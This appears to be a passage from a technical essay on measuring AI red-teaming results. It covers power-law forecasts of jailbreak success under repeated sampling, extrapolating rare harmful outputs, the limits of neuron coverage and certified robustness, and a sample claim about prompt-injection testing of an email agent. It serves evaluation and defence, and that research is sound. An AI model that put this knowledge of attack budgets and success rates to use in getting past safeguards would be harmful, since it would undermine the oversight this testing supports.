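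Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer an explanation for the curve. If every request were equally hard to break, an attack that had broken most of them would soon break nearly all the rest. But some requests are much harder than others, and the hard ones make progress slower. Feng and colleagues assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that are still unbroken then shrinks as

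$$1-\text{ASR}_N \approx (1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *n* is the number of attempts in the small test and α describes how many requests are very hard to break. If 60% are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 24% will be unbroken after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000, they had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

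The fitted numbers apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. They can differ so much between attacks that the attacks' ranking changes with the number of attempts. Random alterations did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM on the first attempt against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, but were ahead by the 15th. A tester who compares attacks on a single attempt may therefore underestimate the one that an attacker who makes many attempts would use.

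The formula did not fit the data in *Depth, Not Breadth*. Some requests succeeded on almost every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100. A beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so it predicts that all of them will eventually succeed. The researchers had to add a group of requests with no chance of success to the model. But 100 attempts cannot show which requests belong in that group. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt would fail all 100 attempts 99% of the time, but would succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts 63% of the time.

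*Escaping Alignment* (2026) also disputes that success rates follow a clean power law. Earlier work reported that the law gives way to faster, exponential growth at large numbers of attempts, but *Escaping Alignment* says the limited size of the datasets could explain this apparent change. Forecasts have worked fairly well over a tenfold increase in attempts, but such disagreements matter more the further someone extends the curve.

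### Forecasting behaviour that nobody has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that had not occurred in testing at all. A model may refuse a request every time a tester sends it and still have a small chance of answering. They

1. measured this chance for each of several hundred requests, often by reading the model's internal probabilities for one particular harmful answer;
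2. took the ten requests with the highest chances;
3. fitted a line that relates how high a chance is to how rare such requests are;
4. extended the line to predict the worst request in a much larger set.

If *p* is the chance for one request, they use the score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with *p*. Among *n* requests, they expect the highest score to be around the value *Q(n)* that only one request in *n* exceeds, where

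$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

for constants *a* and *b*. The theory of extreme values suggests such a line for many distributions, provided the sample reaches far enough into the tail.

Of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

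Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous advice in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete replies and looked for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a red-teaming budget on generating many requests with a cheap model or fewer with a better one. The forecasts identified the more successful option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often the better one. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

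Jones and colleagues never predicted more than a thousandfold increase, and both sets of requests came from the same source. That would not hold if an attacker adapted to the model's replies.

### Coverage of neurons and categories

A different way to justify stopping is to show that the tests have exercised every part of the system. For neural networks, where line coverage is no help, *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input raises its output above a threshold *t*. For a set of tests *T*,

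$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{\text{number of neurons with output above } t \text{ for some input in } T}{\text{number of neurons}}$$

A standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Testers can therefore use the share of neurons activated to detect when a large test set leaves parts of a network inactive.

But a failure may depend on a combination of neurons. If a network fails only when neurons A and B are both active, one test that activates A and another that activates B will cover both neurons but miss the failure. With 1,000 neurons that can each be on or off, there are about 10³⁰¹ combinations, so no test set can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Testers could also raise neuron coverage with images of random noise that no user would send.

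*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. If high coverage does not reliably indicate robustness, a tester cannot use it as evidence that few failures remain.

Researchers have responded with finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines one that divides the range of outputs each neuron had in training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes others based on pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. These would help with A and B if they were in neighbouring layers, but not with a failure that depends on five neurons. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022)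 still consider such measures useful for comparing test sets and inspecting a network, and provide a tool that calculates six types.

Coverage may be more useful for guiding a search than for deciding when it is complete. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), DeepXplore looks for inputs on which several networks disagree, while also trying to activate new neurons. A disagreement points to a possible failure. If neuron coverage is a poor guide, the program wastes some effort, but the disagreements it finds are still real.

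Categories of harm raise a similar problem. A search like *Rainbow Teaming* might use an archive with 100 slots, one for each combination of ten types of harm and ten styles of attack. Filling every slot shows that the target has at least one weakness in each, but not how many others there are. If a slot stays empty, the search failed to find an attack there, but one may still exist. Even a full archive gives no information about types of attack that the designers did not think of, because those have no slot.

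### What a proof covers

For some systems, a tester can replace sampling with a proof. An image classifier has certified robustness around a photograph if someone has proved that no change to the photograph below a certain size alters the label the classifier assigns. The proof covers every change that small, including those no search would reach.

One way to prove this uses a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change. Suppose the highest score for a photograph exceeds the second highest by *m*, and moving a distance *d* away from the photograph changes any score by at most *Ld*. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most 2*Ld*, so the label cannot change as long as

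$$d < \frac{m}{2L}$$

If the gap is 4 and *L* is 2, no change smaller than 1 can alter the label. Proving a low value of *L* is difficult for a large network. If the lowest value anyone can prove is 200, the certified distance falls to 0.01, even if the classifier is much more robust than that.

Proofs therefore give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs correctly, attacks fool it on 50 of them, and a proof shows that 30 of the rest are safe. Its robust accuracy on these photographs is between 30% and 50%. The other 20 might also be safe, or the attacks might have missed failures on them.

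For text, a tester can sometimes try every input in a region. If a sentence has 20 words and each has 50 permitted replacements, there are only 1,000 ways to change one word. If a filter always gives the same answer to the same text, a tester who tries all 1,000 will know whether it fails on any of them. But there are about 4.8 trillion ways to change five words, and a user may write a completely different sentence.

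A proof also does not cover changes outside its region, so a certificate for tiny changes to pixels does not apply to a sticker on a road sign. It does not show that the original label was right either, since a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can be proven to make the same mistake under every tiny change. A proof also needs an exact definition of safe behavior, which is hard to write for a chatbot's replies.

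The real system may also differ from the one in the proof. Böhme mentions a 2017 theft of $31 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform. The thief exploited a flaw in the implementation of a formally verified protocol.

### Wording a claim

Suppose a company has tested an AI agent that reads and answers customers' emails, and found no case in which the agent sent private data to the wrong person. "Our red team found the agent to be secure" would go far beyond the evidence. With invented numbers, a defensible report might read:

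> We tested the version of the agent that we released on 1 March. We drew 10,000 emails independently at random from those that customers sent in February, and ran the agent once on each. A program flagged 12 possible leaks, but two reviewers found that none was real. The program had recognised 90% of the leaks in a separate set of labelled examples. If it recognises the same share in customers' emails, we have 95% confidence that the agent leaks data on fewer than 0.034% of such emails. We also ran an automated prompt injection attack on 300 scenarios, drawn at random from a larger collection that we wrote ourselves. The attack could make 800 queries per scenario. It had access to the agent's replies and actions and a description of our filter, but not to the model's parameters. Two reviewers read the final transcript of every run and found no leak. We have 95% confidence that this attack,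 with this budget, succeeds on fewer than 1% of scenarios in the collection. Two specialists then spent 40 hours each studying the filter and designing attacks against it. They found no leak, but we cannot estimate a failure rate from this result. We did not test attachments, languages other than English, or attackers who can query the agent more than 800 times. We make no claim about other methods of attack or later versions of the agent.
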